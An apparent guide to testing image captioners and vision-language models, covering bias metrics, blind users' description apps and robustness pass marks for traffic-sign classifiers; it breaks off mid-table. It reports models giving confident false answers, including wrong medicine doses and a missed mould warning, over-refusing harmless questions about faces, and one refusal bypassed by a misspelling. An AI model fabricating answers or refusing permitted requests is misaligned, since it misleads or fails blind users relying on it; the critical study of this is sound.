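score = the largest value, over all groups, of P(g and w) − P(g) × P(w).

Suppose women appear in 30% of images, "baby" applies to 5%, and both apply to 3%. The score is 0.03 − (0.30 × 0.05) = 0.015, which is above the study's threshold of 0.005, so a person reviews the captions that wrongly mention a baby. Because P(g and w) cannot exceed P(w), a word that applies to fewer than 0.5% of images can never score above the threshold. The paper's example of a stereotyped error is a gun in the caption of a photograph of a Black person, and guns could easily be that rare in a collection of everyday scenes.

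Another test compares how often captions mention an object that is in the photograph when different groups are pictured with it. Wang and colleagues applied this test to VinVL for up to 500 types of object, allowing for the size and position of everything in the photograph. They found differences by gender for 23 types and by skin tone for 20. VinVL mentioned ties less often when the main person was a woman, even when she was wearing one. But with a 95% confidence interval for each of 500 types, chance alone would give about 25 differences, so the totals are not evidence of widespread stereotyping.

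To measure demeaning language, they counted caption words that appear on lists of offensive terms. They also counted four errors with a known history: calling Black men "boys", calling women "girls", calling Black people animals, and wrongly mentioning a weapon in a picture of a Black person.

| Captions containing | VinVL, COCO | Human, COCO | VinVL, Conceptual Captions | Human, Conceptual Captions |
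|---|---|---|---|---|
| A listed offensive word: best estimate (range) | 0 (0–977) | 58 (13–2,492) | 28 (7–613) | 37 (11–662) |
| One of the four historical errors | 27 | 178 | 45 | |
| "Female" as a noun for a woman | 0 | 33 | | 9 |

(The paper prints "COCO" beside both 58 and 37, but its comparison of the two collections implies that 37 belongs to Conceptual Captions.) The ranges are wide because many words have both harmless and offensive meanings. The lower figure includes only words whose meanings are all offensive, while the upper figure includes words with any offensive meaning.

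VinVL's captions appear much less offensive than the human captions it was trained on, and Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because its vocabulary is less varied. The number of captions probably matters too, since each COCO photograph has five human captions and only one from VinVL. If the human count covers all five, the 178 historical errors in human captions average about 36 per set of captions, not far above VinVL's 27.

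Most of the historical errors involved calling women "girls". A count can show how often a captioner does this, but not how it affects readers. In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) make this distinction between a system's behaviour and its effects central to their newer definitions of stereotyping, demeaning and erasure.

### One measurement from caption to result

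Wang and colleagues regard leaving a person out of a caption as demeaning because it is a form of dehumanisation. They tested whether VinVL's captions left out darker-skinned people more often.

1. They kept COCO photographs in which people fill more than 10% of the picture, since a caption can reasonably ignore distant passers-by.
2. They took the skin-tone label of the largest person from Zhao and colleagues' data.
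3. A program broke VinVL's caption into objects, attributes and relations. "A woman riding a brown horse" gives the objects "woman" and "horse".
4. The program looked up each word's commonest meaning in WordNet, a database of word meanings, to determine whether the caption mentioned a person.
5. They calculated the share of captions without a person for each group and subtracted the lighter-skinned share from the darker-skinned share.

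Suppose VinVL's captions leave out the person in 40 of 800 photographs of darker-skinned people (5.0%) and 295 of 7,600 photographs of lighter-skinned people (3.9%). The gap is 1.1 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.6. These counts are invented, but the study found nearly the same result, a gap of 1.13 points, plus or minus 1.57.

The true gap could therefore be anywhere from 0.4 points in favour of darker-skinned people to 2.7 points against them. The result is not statistically significant, but this does not show that VinVL treats the groups equally. Most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of darker-skinned people in COCO. With about twice as many photographs, a gap of this size would have been borderline significant.

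The same test gave a gap of 0.22 points for the vision component's labels and 0.03 for the human captions. Wang and colleagues suggest that VinVL as a whole may amplify the harm, although these gaps are not significant either. The comparison also favours the human captions because the study combined all five for each photograph, so a person counted as left out only if all five writers omitted them. This makes omissions rarer and any gap between groups smaller.

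Several assumptions about who is in the picture can fail. A caption passes even if it mentions only a smaller person in the background and ignores the person whose label the test uses. For Conceptual Captions, which has no labels for people, the researchers assumed that a person was present whenever the human caption mentioned one. In one caption, the program took the word "pop" to mean a father. Another caption referred to whoever had posted the image, and a third described an abstract painting whose content viewers could reasonably disagree about.

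### Four harms and five families of measurement

Katzman and colleagues sorted existing fairness tests for image taggers into five families and asked which harms each could detect. They count four types of representational harm and leave out denying self-identification, which they treat as a harm to an individual that can lead to the other four. The table gives some of their examples for two of the four types.

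| Family | What the tester examines | Sign of stereotyping | Sign of erasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidence | Whether known problem tags or pairings occur | "Boyish" and "girly" are available tags | "Bible" is available, but not "Quran" or "Torah" |
| Distribution | How often each group gets each tag | Men get more profession tags | Foods from the Global South are just "food" |
| Performance | Accuracy for each group | "Doctor" is more accurate for men | Objects from the Global North get more accurate tags |
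| Perturbation | Whether an edit changes the tags | Matching headshots of male and female politicians get different tags | "Person" disappears when an edit adds an assistive device |
| Internals | What the system relies on | It relies on a truck when it wrongly tags a woman "man" | It ignores wheelchair users when it tags a group "people" |

All five families can also detect reifying and demeaning, so readers can't tell from the choice of test which harm a developer had in mind. A report that a captioner "passed a bias test" is of little use unless it specifies the harm. Katzman and colleagues take even a perfect score at identifying people's gender as a sign of reifying, because nobody can reliably tell a person's gender from a picture.

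Fixing one of these harms can also cause another. Suppose a developer removes "man" and "woman" from a system's vocabulary to avoid misgendering people. The system then describes a march of women demanding the vote as "people walking in a street". That caption is accurate but leaves out what the women were marching for. Restoring the words would make the march recognisable but bring back the risk of misgendering people in other photographs.

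Katzman and colleagues suggest that the intended use can help settle such conflicts. A social media company might remove the words, while developers of a tool for blind people might decide that omitting information is worse than occasionally getting it wrong. Zhao and colleagues note that some blind people want captions to mention race in certain contexts. Blind users also ask for descriptions of faces.

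### Tests on vision-language models

In *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026) had six open VLMs caption COCO photographs of 1,065 men and 1,065 women. They counted a caption as wrong if it used words for the other gender or for both, and as right if it used no gendered words. A model that always wrote "person" instead of "man" or "woman" would therefore get a perfect score. The researchers also record how often captions mention gender, which a tester needs to tell whether a model identifies gender correctly or just avoids mentioning it.

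The gap in error rates ranged from 1.69 percentage points higher for women with Idefics3 to 0.19 points higher for men with Qwen3-VL, net differences of 18 photographs and two photographs. On a smaller collection of 119 men and 119 women, the gap reversed direction for three models. Xiang and colleagues sensibly warn against judging a model on a single dataset, but each reversed gap on the smaller collection amounts to one photograph.

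The other task is better evidence for the warning. The models had to choose between "his" and "her" in phrases such as "the doctor and his/her stethoscope", so they could not avoid gender. MiniCPM-o's error rate was 27.5 points higher for women than for men, although its gap in COCO captions was only 0.09. After eight examples showing only women, its error rate was 27.2 points higher for men. Examples of one gender usually shifted captions in the same direction, but by much less, and standard caption-quality scores barely changed. A developer who puts sample captions in a product's prompt should therefore test for bias with those samples included.

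Race is less well covered. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *VisBias*, collected 11,200 descriptions from each of several VLMs, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both since replaced by newer models. The descriptions often mentioned that people were Black or Asian but much more rarely that they were white, as did COCO's human-written captions. They also linked "doctor" mainly with men and "nurse" with women, although the test had equal numbers of men and women in both jobs. There were only ten photographs for each combination of race, gender and occupation, so one picture can have a large effect. For example, GPT-4V's distinctive words for Hispanic people included "baguettes", presumably because one or two of the photographs were taken in a bakery.

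### The objection to the labels

Most of these comparisons sort strangers by appearance into male or female and lighter- or darker-skinned, which is itself on the list of harms. Wang and colleagues concede that by using such labels they may have erased or mislabelled some people. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are subjective and may not match how people identify, but defend them as a way to evaluate systems separately for each group.

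A person's gender, race or ethnicity is often hard to label from an image. Zhao and colleagues' workers were unsure of the gender of 26.6% of the people they saw. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), which automatically labelled a huge collection of web images, more than half of the boxes drawn round people were marked "unclear" for race or ethnicity. A study that drops these people tests the captioner only on those who are easiest to classify.

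Zhao and colleagues also checked whether the workers' backgrounds affected their labels, since 77.1% of the workers were white. Pairs of workers from different racial groups disagreed about skin colour no more than pairs from the same group. That makes the labels more consistent but does not show that the people in the photographs would accept them.

The objection is strongest against tests of whether a captioner used the right gender, because only the person pictured can confirm their gender. It is weaker against tests of whether a captioner leaves out darker-skinned people, because the captioner works only from the picture, so what matters is how a person looks to others.

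Wrong skin-tone labels can distort the measured gap between groups. Suppose a test set has 920 photographs of lighter-skinned people and 100 of darker-skinned people, roughly COCO's proportions. If workers wrongly label 2% of the lighter-skinned people as darker, they add 18 photographs to the smaller group, making about 15% of its labels wrong. A true gap of 2 points would then appear as about 1.7. Labeling errors that are not random can also create a gap where none exists. For example, poor light makes skin look darker and may also cause a captioner to miss people, so a tester could mistake a problem with dark photographs for a racial one.

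A developer can reduce both problems by photographing volunteers in controlled light and asking them how they describe themselves. Volunteers may differ from the people in users' photographs, but the developer can ask them whether they find the captions demeaning, which crowd workers can't answer for them.

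## Photo descriptions for blind users: a staged pilot and a controlled test

Blind people know better than crowd workers which details they need from a caption and which errors would hurt them. But they usually can't see whether a caption is right, so developers who test with them also need other evidence of accuracy. Be My AI, which describes photographs for blind and low-vision people, went through months of trials with them before its release in September 2023. Researchers have since tested similar models on a fixed set of blind people's photographs, and in daily life with a small group who kept diaries.

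### The Be My AI pilot

Be My Eyes runs an app that connects blind people with sighted volunteers, who look through the phone's camera and describe what they see. In March 2023 it began working with OpenAI to add automatic descriptions from GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. The main public account of this pilot is OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), which describes how the company tested the model and what it found.

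Nearly 200 blind and low-vision people tested Be My AI from March to early August. By September the pilot had grown to 16,000 testers, who requested an average of 25,000 descriptions a day, or about 1.6 each.

Testers reported hallucinations and basic errors, and complained that the model sometimes presented them in a matter-of-fact, confident tone. One tester received a description of an item that was not on the menu.

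OpenAI reports that errors became noticeably rarer and less severe during the pilot, and that testers noticed better text reading and more detailed descriptions. It published no error rates to support this. Fewer complaints would be weak evidence of a better model, because testers also learn to take clearer photographs and stop asking questions that the tool answers badly. The group also grew eightyfold, so most of the testers in September had not been testers in April.

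Measuring the improvement would have taken fairly little work. Suppose sighted reviewers had checked 1,000 random descriptions from April and another 1,000 from August, with the users' permission, and found errors in 10% and 7%. The margin of error for the difference would be about 2.4 percentage points, so a drop of 3 points would be large enough to show a real fall. OpenAI had some experience with this kind of check, since it sampled users' requests in a separate trial with over 1,000 other testers to learn what they asked for.

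The absolute error rate matters as well as the trend. At 25,000 descriptions a day, a serious error in only 1% of them would mean 250 seriously flawed descriptions daily. OpenAI does not report a maximum error rate that Be My AI had to stay within before the pilot grew from 200 people to 16,000, or before release.

The pilot affected how Be My Eyes presented the product. The company warned testers and future users not to rely on Be My AI to read prescriptions, check ingredients for allergens or cross a street, and never to use AI in place of a white cane or guide dog. Users could also leave the automatic description at any time and connect to a human volunteer. This helps when the output indicates that the model couldn't identify something, but a user who hears a fluent, false description has no obvious reason to call a volunteer.

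Problems continued after release. In *Beyond Visual Perception*, Xie, Yu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 users of Be My AI and examined 50 of its descriptions, taken from four of the interviewees and from social media. They found invented details and wrong judgements of people's age or gender. Users coped by relying on sound and their memory of a place, or by asking a person. The pilot had not eliminated such errors, though interviews and shared examples can't show how often they occurred.

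### What expert testers found

OpenAI also asked outside specialists to look for failures, a practice called red teaming. These specialists found errors that most of the pilot's testers would have had trouble noticing.

When two pieces of text were close together in a scientific diagram, GPT-4V sometimes merged them into a term that does not exist. For instance, it could combine "multipotent hematopoietic stem cell" with the neighbouring label "self-renewing division". The same fault could attach a price to the wrong dish on a menu, or a dose to the wrong medicine on a printed list. GPT-4V also missed characters and mathematical symbols, and misread positions and colour codes.

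Medical experts found that the model could confuse left and right in scans. By convention, a scan shows the patient as if facing the viewer, so the right side of the image is the patient's left. A model that does not apply this convention can describe everything else correctly and still put the disease in the wrong lung. The model also answered the same question correctly on one occasion and incorrectly on another, so a single correct answer in a test was poor evidence that it would answer correctly again.

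One of the experts' checks resembled a metamorphic test. They showed GPT-4V the flags of different US states and asked which state to move to, then repeated the question with the flags in reverse order. The order should not affect the advice, but the model favoured whichever flag came first.

OpenAI concluded that GPT-4V was unfit for any medical function and too unreliable to identify dangerous chemicals or foods. The experts reported examples without saying how many images they tried, so their findings justify a warning about a type of task but don't provide a failure rate. They also chose many of their images from science and medicine, so the model still had to be tested on everyday photographs, such as a tilted, blurry one of a soup can.

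### The dispute over faces

Testers in the pilot repeatedly asked Be My AI to describe faces, including their own. They argued that a sighted person gets this information just by standing in a public place or looking in a mirror. One tester wrote about how much it meant to have descriptions of family members, including some who had died.

OpenAI was cautious because of privacy, privacy laws, and the risk of biased output. At launch, GPT-4V was supposed to refuse requests to identify people in images, infer sensitive traits such as age or race, or draw conclusions about people that the picture can't support, such as a stranger's job. In internal tests, it refused more than 98% of requests to identify someone. OpenAI said it was designing an exception for Be My AI that would let it describe faces without naming people.

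The case for this compromise is that naming people and describing them carry different risks. If a tool named strangers, any user could learn the identity of someone on a bus, whereas mentioning a beard and a smile gives a blind passenger only information that the other passengers can already see. Age, race and gender are harder cases because the model has to infer them from appearance and may be wrong. The later reports of misjudged ages and genders suggest that the released product described such traits at least sometimes.

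The compromise falls short of what some testers wanted, because sighted people can recognise friends and public figures as well as see what they look like. OpenAI acknowledged this and asked whether blind people should receive special consideration, but did not settle the question.

In its refusal tests, OpenAI also counted how often the model refused requests it was supposed to refuse, but gave no figure for how often it refused harmless ones. A model that refused every question about people would score 100% on OpenAI's measure, but it couldn't tell a blind user whether a friend is smiling in a photograph. A test with blind users should report both rates.

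### What users need from a product caption

Garg, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, studied one everyday task, identifying packaged products such as food, toiletries and cleaning supplies. They first surveyed 86 blind and low-vision adults in the United States in March 2025 to learn what a correct caption needs to include. The title comes from one respondent's explanation of why the tools fail.

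All the respondents already used AI to describe images, and 66 of the 86 used Be My AI for products. More than 80% had a university degree. The survey therefore covered experienced users, and beginners may have more trouble.

Many people said they would rely on AI for tasks that Be My Eyes warns against. Asked how they would read a medicine label, 39 people said they would use only AI most or almost all of the time, and 32 said the same about checking for allergens. These answers cover all AI tools and describe preferences, so they don't show how often anyone ignored a particular warning. They are still a good reason for developers to test their systems on medicine labels instead of assuming that a warning will stop people from using AI to read them.

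The most frequent complaint was that captions were accurate but left out something essential. A caption might say "beans" but not which kind, or describe everything about a lipstick except its colour. Captions that were nearly right could be more dangerous. One respondent's tool identified canned pears as canned peaches, to which her husband was severely allergic. Touch would not have revealed the mistake, because both come in the same kind of can. More than half of the respondents checked product captions with a sighted person rarely or less often.

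Two-thirds of those who answered the question said taking a good photograph was the hardest part of the process. Most people needed two or three attempts. Apps offer some help, such as beeps as a barcode comes into view, but only six people felt very or extremely confident that they knew why a photograph had failed. One respondent pointed out that telling someone blind from birth that a photograph is poor is little use without telling them how to fix it. Developers should therefore test an app's advice on retaking a photograph as well as its captions.

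### Building a test from blind people's photographs

For the controlled test, Garg and colleagues selected and labelled images from VizWiz, a collection of photographs taken by blind people. Five crowd workers had already captioned each photograph and marked any quality problems.

1. They started with 23,431 photographs and kept those that contained text and that at least three of the five workers could caption. This left 14,398.
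2. They formed two groups. At least four workers had to find no fault in a clear photograph, and at least four had to report a fault in a flawed one. This gave 2,599 clear and 5,432 flawed photographs.
3. They removed photographs with no packaged product or more than one, and items that were hard to verify, such as clothes and books.
4. They labelled each product by type, brand and variety, for example "kidney beans", "Great Value" and "light red". A second researcher checked every label, and the team dropped photographs when they couldn't establish what the product was.

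The final set had 729 clear photographs and 1,130 flawed ones. The main flaws were blur, framing that cut off part of the product, and rotation of more than 45 degrees.

Garg and colleagues gave every photograph to four VLMs with the same instructions. They chose GPT-4.1 because Be My AI, Microsoft's Seeing AI and ChatGPT all used OpenAI models of that generation. They chose Gemini 2.5 Flash because it was also widely used. The other two, Llama 3.2 (90 billion parameters) and Molmo (72 billion), are open models that people can run on their own computers, which addresses some users' worries about privacy. The researchers ran both open models in compressed form.

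Four researchers then marked all 7,436 captions by hand, without knowing which model had written each one or which faults the photograph had. A caption counted as correct only if it gave the right product, brand and variety. Small spelling mistakes were acceptable, but "grilled chicken" for fried chicken was not. An automatic score such as BLEU could have treated "Diet Coke" as nearly correct for a can of Coke Zero. On a shared sample of 200 captions, the researchers' agreement was 0.859, where 1 is perfect.

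The test includes only photographs that most crowd workers could caption, so any photograph a model gets wrong is one from which sighted people could still get the answer. In daily use, some photographs are too poor for anyone to read, so accuracy over all photographs would probably be lower. The test also leaves out the 6,367 photographs that fell between the clearly good and clearly flawed groups in step 2, so it provides little evidence about photographs of intermediate quality.

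### Accuracy on clear and flawed photographs

The table gives the share of captions that were fully correct.

| Photographs | Number | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 | Molmo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| All flawed | 1,130 | 74.9% | 71.7% | 44.1% | 36.1% |
| Blur only | 143 | 78.3% | 79.0% | 49.7% | 51.7% |
| Bad framing only | 250 | 83.6% | 76.4% | 55.6% | 49.6% |
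| Rotation only | 55 | 89.1% | 87.3% | 70.9% | 34.5% |
| Blur and bad framing | 242 | 71.1% | 67.8% | 36.4% | 35.5% |
| Blur and rotation | 75 | 57.3% | 66.7% | 36.0% | 18.7% |
| Bad framing and rotation | 146 | 77.4% | 70.5% | 47.3% | 28.1% |
| All three | 132 | 63.6% | 65.2% | 27.3% | 15.9% |

(The rows for single faults and combinations omit 87 photographs with rarer problems, such as bad lighting or a hand in the way.)

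GPT-4.1 failed on 11 of the 729 clear photographs and 284 of the 1,130 flawed ones, so its failure rate was about 17 times as high on flawed photographs. A developer who tested only on clear photographs would have missed the higher failure rate.

Clear photographs would also have been a poor guide to choosing between the two open models, because Llama and Molmo scored within one point of each other on them. When the only fault in a photograph was rotation, Llama identified 39 of 55 products and Molmo identified 19. People who can't see the label have no easy way to hold a packet the right way up, so this difference could determine which model is usable.

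Some of the smaller differences are less reliable. GPT-4.1 did worse on photographs with blur and rotation than on those with all three faults, but only 75 photographs had just blur and rotation. The 57.3% result for that group has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the difference could easily be chance.

Garg and colleagues also used logistic regression, a statistical model that estimates how each fault changes the odds of a correct caption. For GPT-4.1, they report that blur lowers those odds by 93.8%. This does not mean that accuracy falls by 93.8%. Odds are the number of correct captions divided by the number of incorrect ones:

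- clear photographs: about 61 correct for each incorrect, or 98% accuracy;
- blurred photographs: about 61 × (1 − 0.938) ≈ 3.8 correct for each incorrect, or 79% accuracy.

Combined faults did less damage than the single faults would suggest. GPT-4.1 was right on 71.1% of photographs with both blur and bad framing, compared with about 24% if the two faults' effects on the odds had multiplied. Garg and colleagues suggest that once a photograph is poor enough, further damage makes little difference. The selection of photographs may also have contributed, because a photograph with two faults stayed in the test only if most crowd workers could still caption it. This probably removed the cases where the combination did the most harm.

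Many of the wrong captions sounded plausible. When a photograph of a 12-pack of Sprite Zero cut off the brand name, GPT-4.1 called it Dr Pepper Zero and the other three models called it Pepsi Zero. Gemini described a can of kidney beans in a blurred photograph as Dole sliced strawberries in syrup, and added details of the lettering on the label. Very small differences between photographs could also matter. All four models failed to identify a box of Mucinex, a cough medicine, in a blurred, sideways photograph that cut off half of the "M". Three of the four identified it correctly in a second photograph that showed the whole letter.

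The accuracy figures do not separate false captions from incomplete ones. "A can of Great Value beans" would be marked inaccurate for leaving out the variety, as the strawberry caption was. The instructions told the models to avoid vague language, which may have encouraged them to guess.

A product could handle uncertainty better by leaving out only the doubtful parts of a caption. Garg, Tang and colleagues (2025) call this partial abstention in a preprint of *It's trained by non-disabled people*. The software could generate several captions of one photograph and keep only the details on which they agree. For the blurred can, the user might hear that it is a can of food with unclear contents, then take another photograph or ask a volunteer. Garg and colleagues did not test this. Every caption may also contain the same wrong guess, just as three different models all chose Pepsi.

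The test used photographs with real flaws instead of synthetic damage, so the clear and flawed groups differ in more than image quality. If blurred photographs more often show small packets with small print, some of the loss comes from the print.

The test also leaves out information that users most need for safety. Garg and colleagues could not reliably label expiry dates or ingredient lists, so no model had to read them. This may explain why people in the survey complained about rounded packaging, yet a rounded label alone made almost no difference to GPT-4.1 in the test. The model only had to name the product, whereas one respondent wanted to read all the instructions that wrap around a bottle of eye drops.

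### Two weeks of daily use

A fixed set of photographs can't show what people ask after hearing a description. Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, studied this by giving 20 blind and low-vision people an app called VisionPal for two weeks each, between October and December 2024. The app resembled Seeing AI and used OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o. Users took a photograph, heard a one-sentence description and could then ask questions. Afterwards they rated the answers and recorded where they were and what they wanted to know.

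The participants produced 551 diary entries and asked questions in 375 of them. One man asked about the handles and proportions of his clay sculptures. Another, who was moving house, asked which of several boxes had come from a pet-food shop. A Paralympic athlete used the app to check that her guide dog was still nearby while she ran on a treadmill. A developer choosing test images probably wouldn't think of all these uses.

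Researchers compared each output with its photograph and found no hallucination in 91.8% of the first descriptions. The answers to questions were much less reliable. The results below are for the 549 questions that the researchers judged could be answered from the photographs.

| Result | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 311 | 57% |
| Incomplete, but nothing false | 35 | 6% |
| Partly false | 43 | 8% |
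| Entirely false | 79 | 14% |
| Refused | 59 | 11% |
| Ignored the question or technical failure | 22 | 4% |

In total, 122 answers (22.2%) contained something false. Excluding refusals and failures, the share was 26%.

Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues argue that models describe pictures better than they help someone with a task, and suggest that training may reward answers that sound helpful over answers that are accurate. They did not test this explanation. A simpler one is that the questions were harder. A one-sentence description can keep to what is obvious in a photograph, but people ask questions because they need something less obvious, such as the grams of sugar in a serving.

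Of the common tasks, the system did worst at reading. It was asked 156 questions about text or graphics, gave false information in 54 answers and refused to answer 28. Its errors included wrong cooking times and wrong medicine doses, such as 100 mg instead of 200 mg. When text was illegible, it gave confident answers instead of refusing. The 22.2% figure excludes 77 questions that couldn't be answered from the photographs, for instance because they were too blurred. In those cases, the system should have explained the problem and asked for another photograph.

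Participants still rated their satisfaction at 4.13 out of 5 on average and their trust at 3.76. Low ratings often came when they could discover an error. One man asked whether there was blue mould on his cheese, and the app said there was none. He gave a low trust rating because a friend was there and saw the mould. Without the friend, he might have rated the answer highly and eaten the cheese, so good ratings from blind users are weak evidence of accuracy.

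The app's refusals were inconsistent, which bears on the dispute over faces. One participant could not get answers about gender or eye colour, while two others got descriptions of their own appearance. The app read out one person's letter, including details of his salary, but refused to read similar private information for someone else. One person seems to have accidentally got past a refusal by misspelling a request to describe a man. Such inconsistent rules deny blind people information about their own lives and protect other people's privacy only some of the time. One participant would have preferred a best guess with a caveat to a refusal.

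The rates apply to a small and unusual group. All 20 people were experienced users of such apps, and they knew that researchers would read their entries. The researchers had also told them not to make critical decisions from the answers alone, so they may have used the app for fewer risky tasks than they otherwise would. If the 549 questions were independent, the margin of error on the 22.2% would be about 3.5 points. The true margin is probably wider, because the questions came from only 20 people, one of whom asked more than a tenth of them.

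In the same team's earlier diary study, which used an older captioner, only 32% of descriptions received the top accuracy score. That score required a description to match what a person would say, whereas the new one requires only that it contain nothing false. The rise from 32% to 91.8% therefore partly reflects an easier standard.

### Combining a pilot, a controlled test and a diary study

| | Pilot | Controlled test | Diary study |
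|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Whatever thousands of users send | A fixed set with checked labels | Whatever a small group sends |
| Who finds the errors | Users, when they notice | Researchers | Researchers |
| Best at showing | Unexpected uses and rare failures | Accuracy under each condition, and differences between models | How often a group gets false answers in daily use |
| Main weakness | No error rate unless someone checks a sample | Unknown mix of conditions in real use | Too small for rare failures or for comparing many conditions |

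The number of images explains part of the difference. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 answers has a 58% chance of never appearing among 549. A pilot producing 25,000 descriptions a day would contain about 25 such failures daily, but the developer would learn of them only if users noticed and reported them. Garg and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which blind people using an object recogniser on common foods noticed only about half of its errors. If that held for Be My AI, a developer who counted complaints would miss at least half of the errors, and probably far more, since few people report every mistake they notice.

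A developer can combine the methods to estimate how often a product will fail. Suppose a share s of users' photographs are flawed. With GPT-4.1's results from the controlled test, the expected failure rate is

(1 − s) × 1.5% + s × 25.1%.

This gives about 6% if 20% of photographs are flawed, and about 16% if 60% are. The controlled test can't supply s, because the researchers chose how many photographs of each kind to include. A developer can measure s from a random sample of photographs in a pilot or diary study. The result is still a rough estimate, since many real photographs fall between clear and flawed, and users can retake a photograph when they realise something is wrong.

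Blind people should also help decide what counts as a failure. Garg's team began with a survey partly because all of its members were sighted. Respondents needed to know the exact variety of a product, so the team set a test that the answer "a can of food" would fail. In the Be My AI pilot, testers made it clear that refusing to describe faces had a disadvantage, which a test written only by privacy specialists could easily have left out.

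None of these studies tested a model released in 2026. The controlled test used models from 2024 and 2025, and the diary study used one from 2024. *CapProbe* included newer models, but only on sharp, sensibly framed photographs. These results therefore don't show whether the newest models still lose so much accuracy on blind people's photographs. Garg and colleagues have published their labelled set, so a developer can run a new model on it before release. VizWiz photographs have been public for years and may be in a new model's training data, so the developer should also collect fresh photographs from blind users and score them the same way.

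## Setting a pass mark: traffic signs, human vision and repair robots

GPT-4.1 correctly identified 74.9% of the products in flawed photographs taken by blind people, but a developer cannot judge from that score alone whether the model is good enough to release. The developer also needs a pass mark, which sets the range of conditions the system must cope with and how well it must perform within that range. Changing either can turn a fail into a pass. Developers can base the range on the conditions they expect in use or on the limits of human vision, or use a search program to find the smallest changes that make the system fail.

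### Traffic signs: taking the range from the road

In *Robustness testing of AI systems*, Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues (2021) tested two traffic-sign classifiers. The researchers worked at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and LatticeFlow, a company in Zurich. They trained both classifiers on photographs from a public collection covering 43 types of German sign, and tested them on 12,630 other photographs from the same collection. The larger classifier, which had first been trained on ImageNet, was 99.0% accurate, and the smaller one, trained from scratch, was 97.4% accurate.

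The tests were based on what happens to signs and cameras on real roads. Signs get turned, damaged or partly hidden, the light changes with the weather and time of day, and cameras get dirty and wear out. The tests included noise, blur, rotation, shifts in position, and changes in size, brightness and colour. Two further tests altered individual pixels, one changing a few by any amount and the other changing all of them slightly.

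Each test needs a limit, such as rotation by up to 15 degrees. The article uses road conditions to justify the kinds of change but leaves the exact limits to a technical report. A developer could set the rotation limit by measuring how far signs on real roads lean and choosing an angle that covers 99% of them.

For each kind of change, the robustness score is

score = (images classified correctly under every change tried within the range) / (images classified correctly with no change).

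If a classifier reads a sign correctly at every angle except 11 degrees, that sign counts as a failure. This makes the score stricter than average accuracy, and widening the range of angles can never raise it. The score can still be too high, because a program tries only some of the possible angles. The score also excludes signs that the classifier misread before rotation, so a classifier with 97.4% accuracy and a rotation robustness score of 86.5% would read only 84.3% of all the signs correctly at every angle tested.

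Both classifiers scored at least 93.9% for Gaussian noise, rotation, hue and overall brightness. However, their training had included rotations of up to 15 degrees and small colour changes, which Berghoff and colleagues acknowledge partly explains the scores. When all pixels could change slightly, the smaller classifier was robust on about half the images and the larger, more accurate one on almost none. Such changes are closer to a deliberate attack than to bad weather, so a developer could reasonably set a separate pass mark for them.

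Sunlight and shadow rarely fall evenly on a sign, so the researchers then brightened some parts of each image and darkened others. Both classifiers did much worse than when the whole image changed evenly. Stickers on signs are common in cities, and both classifiers also did very badly when a program added a single sticker to the sign. The researchers inspected the smaller classifier's errors and found two failure modes, direct sunlight and very low brightness.

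Combining changes exposed failures that separate tests had missed. The score was 94.7% for shifts in position, 93.0% for changes of size, and 85.5% for both together. The separate tests had failure rates of 5.3% and 7.0%, so at most 12.3% of the images failed either one. Since 14.5% failed the combined test, at least 2.2% passed both separate tests but failed the combined one.

Berghoff and colleagues suggest adding training images of the conditions in which the classifiers failed. They changed their tests in response to the failures, but did not retrain either classifier. They call it "audacious" to use such brittle models where safety matters, although they expect car makers' models to be more robust. They set no pass mark, but argue that regulators should develop test criteria and make them compulsory.

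### A 90% pass mark for heavy rain

BSI then worked with the car-parts maker ZF and the testing company TÜViT on 50 requirements for auditing AI in vehicles. In *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications*, Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues tried out three of them on another traffic-sign classifier. One requires performance to stay within an "allowed worst-case error", which the auditors had to define. They chose heavy rain as the worst case and required accuracy above 90%.

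The researchers added simulated rain to photographs of signs and ran the classifier on 2,580 of them. It scored about 79% and failed. The margin of error is about 1.6 points, too small for chance to explain the failure. The failure is not surprising, because the classifier was trained without any altered images.

The 90% figure is harder to defend than the verdict. Alagarswamy and colleagues reason that heavy rain is common in Germany and that 90% is reliable enough for a system that only shows signs to the driver. They describe the figure as an example and say that experts would have to justify a real one and check that the simulated rain is realistic. At 90%, a driver who passes 40 signs in the rain would see about four displayed wrongly. That may be tolerable on a dashboard, but not if the car adjusts its own speed to the signs. A classifier could also average 90% and still misread every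 stop sign, if stop signs made up less than a tenth of the test.

The exercise is more useful as a procedure in which the auditor chooses and justifies the limits, describes the test, and then records a pass or a fail. BSI's *Automated driving as an AI application area* describes the project as a first step towards a technical guideline.

### Human vision: measuring what people can tolerate

In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) set the range by experiment rather than judgement. Their principle is that a change to an image should not affect the system's decisions if it does not affect people's.

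They first needed a measure of how much an image has changed to the human eye. They used visual information fidelity (VIF), which estimates an altered image's quality compared with the original. A VIF of 1 means that the quality is unchanged. The visual change between an original x and an altered copy x′ is

Δv(x, x′) = 0 if the change is invisible or improves the image, and 1 − VIF(x, x′) otherwise.

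A separate measure, the visual signal-to-noise ratio, determines whether the change is visible. Δv puts blur, frost and noise on one scale, which severity labels do not. It also takes account of the photograph, since the same increase in brightness can improve a dark picture and spoil a bright one.

The experiment had four steps.

1. Hu and colleagues took 50 image changes from two software collections and compared them with a checklist of hazards in computer vision. They found 45 that could create a hazard, and chose eight for the experiment.
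2. For each of the eight, they made 1,000 pairs of original and altered photographs from ImageNet.
3. About 2,000 people, recruited online, saw images for 0.2 seconds each and decided whether they showed a car. Five people judged each image, giving 80,000 answers. Nobody saw two versions of the same photograph.
4. The researchers sorted the pairs by Δv and found the point at which people's accuracy fell significantly below their accuracy on the originals. They did the same for consistency, the share of answers that stayed the same after the change.

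| Change | Limit for accuracy | Limit for consistency |
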